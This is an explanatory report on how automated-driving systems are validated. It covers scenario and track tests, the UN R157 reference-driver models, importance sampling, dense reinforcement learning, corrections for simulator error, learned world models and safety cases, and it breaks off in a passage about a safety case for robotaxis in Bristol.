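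A count of disengagements may miss the most dangerous failures. A driver takes over after noticing a problem, so if neither the driver nor the car detects a pedestrian, there is no disengagement before the collision.

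## What do scenario and track tests establish?

On the road, a car meets dangerous situations rarely and by chance. In a scenario test, an examiner sets one up and checks what the car does. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) proposed scenario tests in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* as an alternative to validation by distance driven, which they considered too expensive for highly automated cars.

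### From a sentence to a test

Menzel and colleagues describe scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car follows a truck in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve". A logical scenario turns the words into variables with ranges. For illustration, the truck's speed might be 60 to 90 km/h, the gap 20 to 100 metres and the radius of the curve 500 to 2,000 metres. A concrete scenario has one value for each variable, such as 80 km/h, 35 metres and 700 metres. According to *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020), adding criteria for passing and failing turns a concrete scenario into a test case.

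People and simulators need scenarios described at different levels of detail. Experts looking for hazards describe them in sentences, while a simulator needs exact numbers that don't contradict one another. The vocabulary also depends on the system's operational design domain (ODD). Scenarios for a motorway system need terms for weather, but those for a system that parks cars in a garage may not.

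Turning a scenario's description into test variables is riskier for a learned driving system than for a brake. Someone has to decide that the truck's speed matters and the picture on its rear doors doesn't. If a network responds to the picture, varying the speeds and gaps won't reveal this, because every test uses the same truck. A pedestrian scenario would likewise miss Koopman's orange shirts unless it varied clothing.

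### Where scenarios come from

Crash records show which situations have hurt people, but they mostly describe crashes by human drivers, who make different mistakes from learned systems. Someone choosing tests from those human crashes would have no reason to check whether a car stops for a vehicle that isn't there. Recorded traffic shows how people change lanes and how often, although most of it is uneventful.

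Experts can look for hazards that nobody has recorded. Menzel and colleagues cite a project in which researchers went through every combination of scenario elements, together with possible failures, for an unmanned vehicle that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder. Examiners can also draw scenarios from traffic law. If national rules require drivers to make way for an ambulance in a traffic jam, an examiner needs a scenario with an ambulance and a jam.

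The German research project PEGASUS tried to turn this material into a method for approving automated cars. It combined virtual tests, proving-ground tests and field tests, as Utesch, Brandies and colleagues describe in *Towards behaviour based testing to understand the black box of autonomous cars*. PEGASUS organises each scenario in layers, including the road, moving objects, the weather and temporary changes such as roadworks, so an engineer can replace sunshine with rain while keeping the road and the traffic the same.

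The international standard ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), gives guidance for scenario testing during product development. It grew out of a Japanese proposal, and an announcement by Japan's economy ministry, METI's *New International Standard Issued for the Scenario-Based Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022), summarises the procedure. The developer sets a safety target, such as outperforming a competent driver, and chooses the ranges to test. It then identifies the critical scenarios within those ranges, runs the tests and compares the results with the target. If the results fall short, the developer revises the system and starts again.

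The standard classifies hazards by whether they affect how the system recognises its surroundings, judges what to do or operates the car. METI claims that this produces scenarios "without omission". That is plausible for the categories, since almost any driving hazard must affect at least one of these steps. But that doesn't mean anyone can list every hazard in each category, such as everything the camera might fail to recognise.

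Japan's carmakers are more open about what their tests leave out. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2026) covers only events that are both foreseeable and preventable, though the association wants developers to collect unforeseeable events and learn from them. The framework also leaves out situations that aren't yet critical, such as driving behind a vehicle whose cargo looks likely to fall, because the association considers anticipation a matter for competition between manufacturers. A careful human driver would hang back from that vehicle, but a system could pass every test in the framework without doing so.

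The association checks its list of scenarios against German, American and Japanese crash data. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes SUNRISE, a European research project that is connecting separate scenario databases so that users can search them as one. Both efforts help find known situations that are missing from a scenario list.

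### Ten parameters with ten values

A logical scenario might have ten parameters, such as the two cars' speeds, the gap between them, the rain and the height of the sun. If the examiner tries ten values of each, there are 10¹⁰, or ten billion, concrete scenarios. At 30 seconds each, one car would need about 9,500 years to cover just this one logical scenario.

*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes combinatorial testing as a standard way to cover every interaction of n parameters without running every possible test. With ten parameters of ten values each, a single test covers 45 pairs of values, one for each pair of parameters. Trying every pair of values at least once takes at least 100 tests, because any two parameters have 10 × 10 pairs of values, and the actual number is somewhat higher. Covering every combination of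 three values takes at least 1,000 tests.

Scenario and track tests work well if failures depend on only two or three parameters. A car that misses pedestrians on wet roads at night will probably fail one of the tests, but it may pass them all if it misses only those who are also wearing reflective clothing and have headlights behind them.

The examiner must also assume that performance doesn't change unexpectedly between the tested values. The physics of braking usually justifies this assumption for brakes, since a car that stops in time from 40 and 60 km/h will also do so from 50. The assumption is less safe for systems that depend on perception. In the IIHS clothing tests, for example, the Honda CR-V braked less for a dummy in white when the street lighting was stronger.

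Even a perfect search through the parameters would not show whether the list of logical scenarios is complete. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) describes an approach that treats recorded scenarios as independent random draws. If one kind of scenario makes up a share p of all scenarios, the chance of not seeing it in N recordings is (1 − p)^N. If p is one in 10,000, about 30,000 recordings give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But the researcher has to assume p in advance. Other researchers tag recordings and measure how well the tags cover the ODD, but this method can't reveal a kind of scenario that nobody has made a tag for.

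In 2018, Menzel and colleagues noted that the usual methods of choosing test values gave no way to determine meaningful coverage. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review conducted with practitioners, included only one study on the completeness of tests for end-to-end systems, and practitioners still didn't know how to set a coverage target. The engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) didn't report any established method for deciding when coverage is sufficient. An authority shown a list of 5,000 passed scenarios should therefore ask how the developer chose them, because the number alone is weak evidence of coverage.

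### A pass mark from an imaginary driver

An examiner can't expect a car to avoid every crash, because another driver may cut in so late that nobody could stop. Some tests therefore use a reference driver, a formula for how a good human driver would react. A crash by the automated car counts as a failure only if the reference driver would have avoided it.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorways at up to 130 km/h. It contains two reference driver models. One uses fixed thresholds and begins to perceive a cut-in when the other car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, because cars normally wander about that far. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The driver brakes only if the cars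 would collide within two seconds at their current speeds.

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). A car in the next lane, travelling at 20 m/s, drifts across at 1 m/s. When it passes the 0.375-metre threshold, the gap between the cars is 20 metres. If the threshold driver were at the wheel:

- The gap would shrink by 10 × 1.15 = 11.5 metres before braking began.
- It would shrink by another 5.5 metres while the braking built up, leaving a speed difference of 7.7 m/s.
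- Full braking would remove that difference over 7.7² / (2 × 7.6) = 3.9 metres.

The threshold driver therefore needs about 21 metres but has only 20, and hits the other car at a relative speed of about 4 m/s. By this standard the crash was unavoidable, so the automated car is allowed to crash too.

The regulation's other reference driver anticipates, starting to react as soon as the other car moves sideways towards it on a course that could end in a collision. In the example, this happens 0.375 seconds earlier, when the gap is 23.75 metres. After a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, 16.25 metres remain. This driver needs only about 14 metres to avoid the same crash, even at 4 m/s², the model's value for comfortable braking.

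The regulation also contains a fixed rule for cut-ins, which takes precedence over both drivers. The automated car must avoid the crash if, when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, the time to collision is more than

v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v_rel is the difference in speed. The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. In the example, the limit is 1.18 seconds. With lanes 3.5 metres wide and cars 1.9 metres wide, the gap at that moment is about 12.8 metres, which gives 1.28 seconds. The automated car must avoid this crash, and it fails if it doesn't.

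| Gap at the 0.375-metre threshold | Threshold driver | Anticipating driver | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 metres | Crashes | Crashes | Crash allowed |
| 20 metres | Crashes | Avoids | Must avoid |
| 25 metres | Avoids | Avoids | Must avoid |

The reference drivers are guidance for situations that the regulation's specific rules don't cover. In those situations, a system must do at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". Under the regulation, automated systems are expected to avoid some crashes that the models classify as unpreventable.

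Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, checked how realistic the two reference drivers are. From recordings of American volunteers' everyday driving, they reconstructed 38 near-crashes in which another car had cut in sharply and the volunteer had braked. They put each reference driver in the volunteer's place. The threshold driver braked later than the volunteer in 27 cases and crashed in three of them. In four other cases, it never braked. The anticipating driver never crashed, but it braked earlier than the volunteer in 28 cases, often much earlier.

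The sample slightly favours the humans because it contains only near-crashes, which humans had avoided by definition. This probably matters little, since only three of the 685 initial events were crashes. The sample also excludes distracted drivers, which is fair when the standard is a careful driver. It excludes drivers who steered out of danger as well. Neither reference driver model can steer, so a real driver may be able to avoid a crash that both models cannot.

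Olleja and colleagues conclude that the threshold driver isn't as competent and careful as it should be, and that the anticipating driver seems overly careful. An authority that used the threshold driver would excuse some crashes that ordinary people avoid. A system built to match the anticipating driver might brake whenever a neighbouring car wobbled, which could cause rear-end collisions. A precise formula makes the verdict repeatable, but the verdict is sound only if the modelled driver is a suitable standard.

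### What a track adds

Most scenario tests take place in simulators because only simulators can run enough of them. Track tests use a real car, so sun glare can affect the camera, and braking and grip depend on the actual brakes, tyres and surface. They can therefore reveal faults in how the car's parts work together, such as the missing link between perception and planning in Motional's car.

One requirement in Regulation No. 157 is well suited to track testing. A car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. A dummy on a moving platform can stand in for the pedestrian. A British project reported in Thatcham Research's *Consumer Safety Confidence Framework* (2022) used two physical test sites as well as virtual tests to assess lane-keeping systems.

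However, a team can test only a tiny fraction of the possible cases. If each run takes ten minutes to set up and carry out, the team can do 48 in an eight-hour day and about 12,000 in a year, while the ten-parameter scenario has ten billion cases. Repeating a run doesn't establish much either. If a car passes the same test ten times in a row, an examiner can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails less than 26% of the time, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. A car that hit the pedestrian in one run out of ten, on average, would still have about a 35% chance of passing all ten.

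The pedestrian in these tests is also a dummy, so the examiner can apply the results to real people only by assuming that the network responds to both alike. The IIHS results with reflective strips give some reason to doubt that assumption.

Track tests are most useful for checking a few important cases and whether a simulator predicts what the real car does. A failure on the track is strong evidence against a system, but a pass is good evidence only about the situation tested and weak evidence about others.

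### Why not give the machine a driving test?

Utesch and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, point out that the human brain, like a learned driving system, is a black box whose decision rules are mostly unknown, and that examiners assess it by the learner's behaviour in a driving test. If that is enough to license a person, it may seem unfair to demand more of a machine.

The argument is right that opacity alone can't be a reason to refuse a certificate, or we would have to refuse one to every human. But the human driving test only has to check the skills specific to driving, because it relies on what examiners already know about people. Utesch and colleagues note that a learner may have only about 30 hours of driver training but brings 16 to 21 years of experience of the world, including 10 to 15 as a pedestrian or cyclist in traffic.

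The examiner relies on at least three assumptions:

- The candidate sees roughly what the examiner sees. Two scenes that look identical to a person may look very different to a network.
- The candidate has common sense. Ed Olson, head of the self-driving company May Mobility, gives the example in Tech Brew (2026) of someone walking down the street with a disco ball. A new driver may be distracted by it but will know that it is a person carrying something.
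- The candidate generalises as other people do, so one pedestrian in the test can stand for others.

Learned systems lack these abilities to different degrees. If a detector was trained only on labelled street scenes, its training data may include nothing like a disco ball. Newer driving models built on language and image models have learned from a far wider range of material and may well recognise one. This narrows the gap, but an examiner still can't assume that a model has the ability, and tests of such models' stated reasons show that a model's driving can fail to reflect what it has learned.

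Utesch and colleagues suggest replacing the assumptions with experiments, as psychologists do when they study minds they can't observe directly. The examiner guesses what the system responds to, changes that one thing, and checks whether the behaviour changes. The test might use a hundred pedestrians instead of one, varying their height, clothing, posture and what they carry. If the car stops for all of them, the examiner has evidence that it responds to pedestrians as a class and not to something that only a few of them share. The researchers also propose deliberately looking for ways to make the system fail, running it passively in cars that people drive, and finally letting it drive under supervision.

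These experiments would improve on a short driving test, but their results don't generalise as well as those in psychology. A psychologist can learn something about people in general by testing how many digits a few dozen of them can remember, whereas an examiner who tests how one network responds to clothing learns only about that network, and retraining may change the result. The examiner would have to repeat the experiments after updates, which is possible if the developer automates them.

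Licensing a careless teenager also puts only one bad driver on the road, whereas certifying an ADS can put thousands of copies of the same driver there. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman observes that these copies lack the independence of human drivers. If all the traffic lights fail at once, a fleet of 1,000 cars that responds correctly 98% of the time still has 20 cars in trouble, and if the mistake is in the shared software, all 1,000 may be. Copying also makes a much longer test practical. Six months of testing is reasonable for a driver that will be in 10,000 cars, though nobody would examine a teenager for that long.

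### Learning the test

A developer that knows the scenarios in advance can adjust its system until it passes them, without making it safer elsewhere. This is called overfitting, and it can happen in good faith because engineers naturally work on the cases that fail. If the published test uses a dummy in a black shirt and blue trousers, a team may spend months improving its system's response to that dummy while believing it is improving pedestrian safety.

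*AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental transport policy organisation, warns of this and recommends that authorities continually update and randomise their scenarios. The authority could publish the logical scenario with its ranges and pick the concrete values at random on the day of the test. The developer would then have to prepare for the whole range.

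Random selection also allows a statistical conclusion. If a car passes all 300 tests drawn at random from the ranges, an examiner can say with 95% confidence that it would fail less than 1% of the tests that could have been drawn. A developer's own selection of 300 passed tests doesn't support that conclusion, because the examiner doesn't know how the developer chose them.

Manufacturers could object that random tests are unfair, since one company's system may get easier cases than another's. An authority can reduce the problem by drawing many cases and recording them so that another laboratory can repeat them. A more serious limitation is that a random draw produces only variations on scenarios somebody has already written. If nobody has thought of a pedestrian carrying a mirror, no draw will include one. Updating the list of scenarios helps, but only after somebody has met or imagined such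 a pedestrian.

### When fixing failures hardly helps

Koopman has argued that there may be too many unusual situations for this process to catch up. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary worlds where a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles.

In one hypothetical world, there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once every 100 million miles. In a billion test miles, a developer would see each kind about ten times, and the car would be safe if the developer fixed them all.

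In the other world, there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once every 100 billion miles. A billion test miles again contain about 1,000 surprises, but almost every one is of a different kind, so the developer has seen only about 1% of the kinds. If it fixes all of those perfectly, the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. The developer would have to drive about 69 billion miles, and fix every kind it saw, to halve the rate of surprises.

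A distribution is heavy-tailed if very rare events together make up a large share of the total. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares a severe crash to winning a lottery in reverse, because the most severe crashes do happen but are too rare to appear in the training data. Scenario databases have the same problem, since one compiled from those billion miles would also contain only 1% of the surprises.

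Whether the real world is like this is an open question, and Koopman's own slide has a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". His example also assumes that fixing one surprise does nothing for the others. A developer that trains its system to handle a disco ball may also improve how it handles a mirror or a polished tanker. Koopman accepts in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that working out classes of unusual situations from road data will help. A car that slows down for any unfamiliar object in its path also doesn't need a separate fix for each one, although it must first detect that the object is unfamiliar.

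Waymo's low rate of serious crashes shows that rare surprises haven't prevented a large improvement over human drivers on mild-weather city streets. The heavy-tail argument is about how much risk further testing and fixing can remove, not how much there is to begin with. If surprises that cause serious harm are already rare enough, a developer may not need to find most of them. The argument is much more worrying for a new system with no such record, or for a fleet moving to a place with different surprises.

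An authority can get some idea of which of Koopman's worlds a developer is in by asking how many kinds of surprise its test cars have met only once. Dividing that number by the total number of surprises they have met gives a standard estimate of the chance that the next one will be of a new kind. After a billion miles, the estimate would be close to zero in the world with 100 kinds and about 99% in the world with 100,000. The estimate depends on who decides which surprises are of the same kind. A developer that grouped disco balls, mirrors and tankers together as "shiny objects" would get a lower number, so an examiner would have to check that a fix for one of them also worked for the others.

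## How far can simulation stand in for the road?

In a simulator, an examiner can stage a dangerous situation thousands of times without risk to anyone, but the results are useful only if the car would behave the same way on a real road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) explains that a simulator creates false confidence when it is easier than the real road and misses failures that would happen there, and false alarms when it has faults of its own. False confidence is worse for certification than false alarms, which lead engineers to look for defects the car doesn't have.

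### What the simulator replaces

Simulators differ in how much of the car's surroundings they compute, and therefore in which parts of the driving system they test.

The simplest method is to replay a recorded drive. The system receives the camera images and lidar data (distances measured with laser light) that a car recorded, detects objects and plans a path. This tests perception on real data, including glare and dirt on the lens. But the car never follows the planned path, and a program only compares that path with what the recorded car did. Engineers call this open-loop testing. In closed-loop testing, the system's actions affect the sensor data it receives next.

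Object-level simulation is a closed loop in which a program gives the planner a list of all road users' positions and speeds, then moves the simulated car as the planner commands. This needs little computing power, so a developer can run millions of tests. But it bypasses perception, so a pedestrian on the list counts as detected whatever she is wearing. It also can't test an end-to-end system, which needs sensor data.

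Full sensor simulation generates the camera images and lidar data as well, either from models of light and sensors or with a trained network. All of the driving software then runs, from perception to control, but the real sensors, brakes and tyres are still missing. Some test teams put real parts back, for example by letting a real car on a track react to virtual traffic. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that the usual names for these mixed set-ups don't show which parts are real. An examiner should therefore ask about each part, including the road, the other road users, the sensors, the brakes and the computer.

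### When recorded traffic doesn't react

Replay becomes unreliable when the tested car acts differently from the recorded one. Suppose the recorded car had another car 12 metres behind it, travelling at the same speed. If the tested system drives 2 m/s slower, after six seconds it will be 12 metres behind where the recorded car was, and the replayed car will hit it. A real driver would have slowed down, so the collision is a false alarm.

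Replay can also hide a danger. If other drivers made room in the recording because the car signalled early, they will still make room in the replay for a system that never signals.

The images have a similar problem, because the cameras recorded the street only from where the car was. Software can build a three-dimensional model of the scene from the recording and draw it from new positions. But Waymo (2026) notes that such reconstructions break down visually if the new route differs too much from the original, because parts of the scene were never recorded.

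In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used nuPlan, a large set of driving scenarios, to check how well tests with traffic on fixed paths predict tests with traffic that reacts. The correlation was only about 0.43, where 1 would be perfect, for how often the car came within one second of a collision at intersections. The fixed-path results therefore accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the results with reactive traffic.

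### One crash in a million runs

With closed-loop simulation, an examiner can try to estimate how often a car crashes. The examiner draws situations at random from p, the distribution of situations in real traffic, and counts the crashes. If the true probability of a crash is P per run, the typical error of the estimate after n runs, as a fraction of P, is about

1 / √(nP).

To estimate the probability of a crash per run with a relative standard error of 10%, the examiner needs about 100 simulated crashes. If one run in a million ends in a crash, that takes about 100 million runs. Being 95% confident that the estimate is within 10% of the true value takes nearly four times as many.

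Importance sampling can reduce this number. The examiner draws situations from a different distribution, q, in which dangerous ones are more common, and counts each crash in situation x as p(x)/q(x) of a crash. If q makes a situation 1,000 times as common as it is in traffic, each crash in it counts as a thousandth of a crash.

Suppose another car cuts in hard in one run out of 10,000, and the tested car crashes in 1% of those cases and never otherwise. P is then one in a million. If the examiner makes hard cut-ins happen in half of all runs, each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. Crashes now occur in 0.5% of runs, and multiplying that rate by the weight gives 0.005 × 0.0002, the correct one in a million. Reaching the same 10% precision takes about 20,000 runs instead of 100 million.

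This works because q is high where the car crashes. Now suppose that the car also fails to see one kind of white lorry parked across the road. It meets such a lorry in one run in a million, only when nobody cuts in, and always hits it. This doubles the true crash probability to two in a million. But half of the examiner's runs contain a cut-in, so the lorry appears half as often as in traffic, and the chance that it turns up in 20,000 runs is about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, the examiner reports a crash probability of about one in a million, half the true value, with a narrow margin of error and no sign that anything is wrong. If the lorry does turn up, its crash has a weight of 2, and the estimate jumps to about 100 in a million.

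The formal condition for a correct average is that q is above zero for every situation that occurs in traffic and can lead to a crash. The example meets this condition, so its estimates would average out to the right value over an enormous number of repetitions, but an examiner makes only one estimate.

Choosing q therefore requires knowing roughly where the car fails. Engineers know enough about braking to oversample cut-ins, but nobody would have oversampled reflective clothing before suspecting that it mattered. The estimate also depends on p. If hard cut-ins are twice as common in real traffic as the examiner assumes, the estimate will be half the true value, no matter how many simulations are run.

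### Training the traffic to be dangerous

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues started with a traffic simulation based on recorded human driving. In their test version, the other cars behaved normally most of the time, but at selected moments a neural network set the probability that the most critical car would do something dangerous, such as cutting in. They trained the network by rewarding it for making the estimated crash rate more precise.

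Such training normally fails because almost every moment in traffic is harmless, and the network learns nothing about crashes from harmless moments. The researchers therefore removed these moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, which is why they call the learning "dense". In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed about 20,000 times as often in the trained traffic as in normal traffic. After the researchers weighted each crash, the rate of each type of crash matched its rate in normal traffic within the precision of the experiment. The table shows how many runs it took to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

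| Test | Normal traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m per run | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km per run | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 |

The reduction in testing ranges from about a thousandfold in simulation to over a hundred thousandfold on the tracks. The track tests used a real Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving system, but the cars around it existed only in a simulator. Its sensors had no traffic to detect, so the tests mainly covered how the car planned and moved. Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles, and left weather and other conditions for later work.

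They describe their method as unbiased, meaning that its estimates agree on average with those from their simulation of normal traffic. That is an achievement, but it doesn't show that the simulation matches traffic on real roads.

The study also contains an example of a bad q. When the researchers trained the network in a more usual way, the resulting traffic caused many crashes, but the estimated crash rate was too low. They could tell because they had also run the slow simulation of normal traffic. An examiner who used the fast method to avoid those 190 million runs would have nothing to compare its estimate with. A small number of runs can also miss some types of crash. If the trained traffic provoked one type only once in 1,000 runs, there would be an 89% chance of not seeing it in the 117 runs on the urban track.

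Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, warned that learned searches for failures tend to keep exploiting failures they have already found and neglect the rest. Their method also tracks how much information the search has about each situation, though they demonstrated it only in a simple grid world. Later work, such as *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), has applied dense reinforcement learning to adaptive test environments. Adapting the traffic can improve q, but it can't reveal a perception failure in a simulator that bypasses perception.

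### Correcting the simulator with real drives

Luo and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, use real drives to correct for the simulator's errors. They take n real drives, simulate each of them, and add k further simulations for which there is no real measurement. The estimate of real performance is

mean(F) + β × (mean(G′) − mean(G)),

where F is the real result, G the simulated result for the same drives, and G′ the result of the extra simulations. β says how much the real result changes when the simulated one does. If the simulator indicates that the real drives happened to be unusually easy, the formula corrects for this. A constant error does no harm, because a simulator that always adds two metres to a distance adds them to both G′ and G.

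The gain depends on the correlation ρ between real and simulated results. With the best β, the variance of the estimate is

(1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × Var(F)/n,

compared with Var(F)/n for the real drives alone. With perfect correlation and many extra simulations, most of the uncertainty disappears, whereas with no correlation the simulations are worthless.

The researchers tested this with a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. At intersections, the closest distance to another vehicle had a correlation of 0.995 between real and simulated drives. With 138 real drives and 781 extra simulations, they estimated the average distance as precisely as they would have with 807 real drives. On curvy roads, the variance of the same measure fell by 69.5%.

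In another test of the method, on a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the simulations saved almost no real runs. A learned correction raised the correlation to 0.62, so 145 real runs could replace 200. A developer therefore has to measure the correlation for each quantity it wants to estimate, rather than assume that its simulator is informative.

Even the 0.995 result offers limited reassurance, because the average closest distance was about 10 metres, which means these were mostly ordinary drives. A simulator may predict comfortable gaps well and still be wrong about the last half second before a crash. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates average performance and doesn't capture the rare, extreme outcomes that matter most to a safety examiner.

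### Simulators that have learned to imagine

A world model is a neural network trained on recordings to predict how a scene will change, including in response to the car's actions. Developers use these models to generate sensor data for drives that never happened.

Waymo presented its World Model in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo's model produces lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's route, the road layout, the traffic lights and other road users' behaviour, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex. The model can also use an ordinary dashcam video to simulate what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

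The British company Wayve has developed a series of such models. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes one that generates matching videos for several cameras, set in Britain, the United States and Germany. Its successor, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters and can recreate a scene for differently equipped vehicles or make a scene more dangerous.

These models address a serious weakness of older simulators, which needed every object to be built by hand. They can also test end-to-end systems in closed loop. Whether their scenes are realistic enough is harder to establish.

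Waymo calls its simulations "hyper-realistic", but its announcement contains no measurements. Wayve claims that tests in GAIA-3 closely match real driving and that the share of synthetic tests it has to reject has fallen fivefold, as ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported in December 2025. A fivefold fall could be from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%, and the first would still leave one test in ten unusable.

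Researchers can measure realism by comparing statistics of generated and real images, asking people which look real, checking whether the same detector finds the same objects in both, or comparing how the whole car behaves. For certification, the detector and driving comparisons are the useful ones, because an image that convinces a person may still affect a network differently from a photograph.

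*The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford University policy brief (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), reviews the current benchmarks for world models. Some measure only visual quality and smoothness, while newer ones test whether objects obey physical laws. The brief concludes that none gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in a safety-critical use. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Counter-factual Safety in Automated Driving* adds that the standard measures don't directly test whether a model can judge driving actions that nobody carried out, an ability that closed-loop safety tests require.

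The rarest generated scenes are the hardest to check. A developer can compare a generated rainy street with thousands of real ones, but it probably has no lidar recording of a tornado. The model is most useful for generating these rare scenes, but they are also where there is the least evidence that it is right.

### One learned system judging another

A learned simulator may also share the mistakes of the system it tests. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a world model that underestimates how easily cars skid in the rain. A car trained in that model learns to drive too fast on wet roads, and then gets a good score when the same model tests it.

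Koopman's orange-shirt example shows how this could happen with perception. A world model trained on the same recordings as the driving network would probably also generate pedestrians in orange shirts. The car would stop for all of them, so running more simulated miles would not expose the problem.

The overlap can extend beyond data to models. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a single foundation model powers both the generation of synthetic sensor data and the Critic, which grades the car's driving. GAIA-2 can take its description of a scene from the internal activity of Wayve's driving model. If GAIA-2 had no other information about the scene, it couldn't reproduce anything the driving model had failed to register.

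Such tests are still useful despite the circularity. A crash in a generated scene gives engineers a lead to follow up on a track. World models can also combine familiar things in new ways, such as a known junction and heavy snow. Genie 3's general videos bring in knowledge from outside Waymo's fleet, though getting from video to Waymo's lidar data still needed specialised training. Passes deserve more suspicion, because the simulator and the driving system may share blind spots. An examiner could test for these by keeping recordings from a city or season out of both networks' training, then checking whether the simulator reproduces what the car did there.

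### What makes a simulator credible

In a survey of practitioners described in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), about half of the follow-up responses mentioned that simulators may fail to capture real conditions such as lighting and sensor noise.

The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same scenario in it and in reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies that tried to measure or reduce the gap between the two, and 132 made a direct or matched comparison. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measure, such as what the sensors detected and how the car then behaved. Without both, it is hard to tell whether a visible difference in the images affects the test result.

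A test team can compare several set-ups to find out where the differences between simulated and real driving arise. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) did this with a small vehicle and its digital copy, using pure simulation, two mixtures of real and virtual parts, and fully real runs. The study covered a modular and an end-to-end system, but it took place indoors, and results from a small vehicle may not carry over to a full-size car.

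Matched runs support only limited claims. Suppose a team stages 60 hard cut-ins on a track, and the simulator correctly predicts whether the car crashes in each one. The team can then be 95% confident that the simulator is wrong in fewer than 5% of hard cut-ins. In the earlier example, the simulated car crashed in 1% of them. If the simulator missed crashes in another 5%, the real crash rate would be 6%, and the overall crash probability would be six in a million instead of one in a million. Lowering the 5% limit on the simulator's error rate to 0.5% would take about 600 matched runs. Those runs alone would give a fair estimate of how often the car crashes in hard cut-ins, so the simulator would save little work.

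Comparing distances is more efficient. Suppose the simulated gap between the cars typically differs from the measured one by 0.1 metres, and the errors follow a bell curve. An error of more than 0.4 metres in the dangerous direction would then occur about once in 30,000 runs, so an examiner could treat every simulated run with a gap below 0.4 metres as a possible crash. This approach is reasonable for braking and steering, but it doesn't work for perception, because no margin can make up for the detector failing to report a pedestrian.

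Error bounds like these apply only within a stated range. If the team compared braking on dry roads at 30 to 60 km/h, it has no evidence of the simulator's accuracy on wet roads or at 100 km/h, though the simulator will still produce results for them. The developer should therefore record the range in which it has checked the simulator, the errors it found and the effects the simulator leaves out. A June 2026 proposal for the UN's new rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation tool.

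There is no settled method for judging how faithful a learned simulator is. The British government is funding Zenzic's *DriveSafeSim*, a project to develop a framework for judging fidelity both across operating conditions and in how the car behaves. The partners are Wayve, whose own simulators would be judged this way, and a research group at Warwick.

The matched runs also test the simulator with only one version of the driving software. Luo and colleagues used the same version in their real and simulated drives. After retraining, a network may respond differently to the small flaws in generated images, even if the simulator hasn't changed. The developer would then have to repeat at least some of the real runs before relying on the simulator again.

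## Can an outside auditor judge the developer's safety argument?

Road mileage, scenario tests and simulations each support a limited conclusion, so the developer has to explain in a safety case why together they show that a car is safe. The safety case starts with a claim that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, divides that claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. An auditor who can't interpret the network's weights can still check this argument for gaps.

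### A safety case for one city

Suppose a company wants to run robotaxis in Bristol. Its top claim might be that version 7 of its driving system is acceptably safe on Bristol streets with a speed limit of up to 30 mph, at any hour and in any weather except snow. The claim has to name the version, the place and the conditions, and it needs a definition of "acceptably safe", such as at most half as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers have on the same streets. The International Transport Forum (ITF) cites a European Commission expert group that would also require that no group of road users, such as cyclists, faces more risk than it would without automated vehicles.

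Three of the supporting claims could look like this, with invented figures:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects pedestrians in time to stop | It detected all 30,000 pedestrians in recordings kept out of its training | The recorded pedestrians are like those in Bristol |
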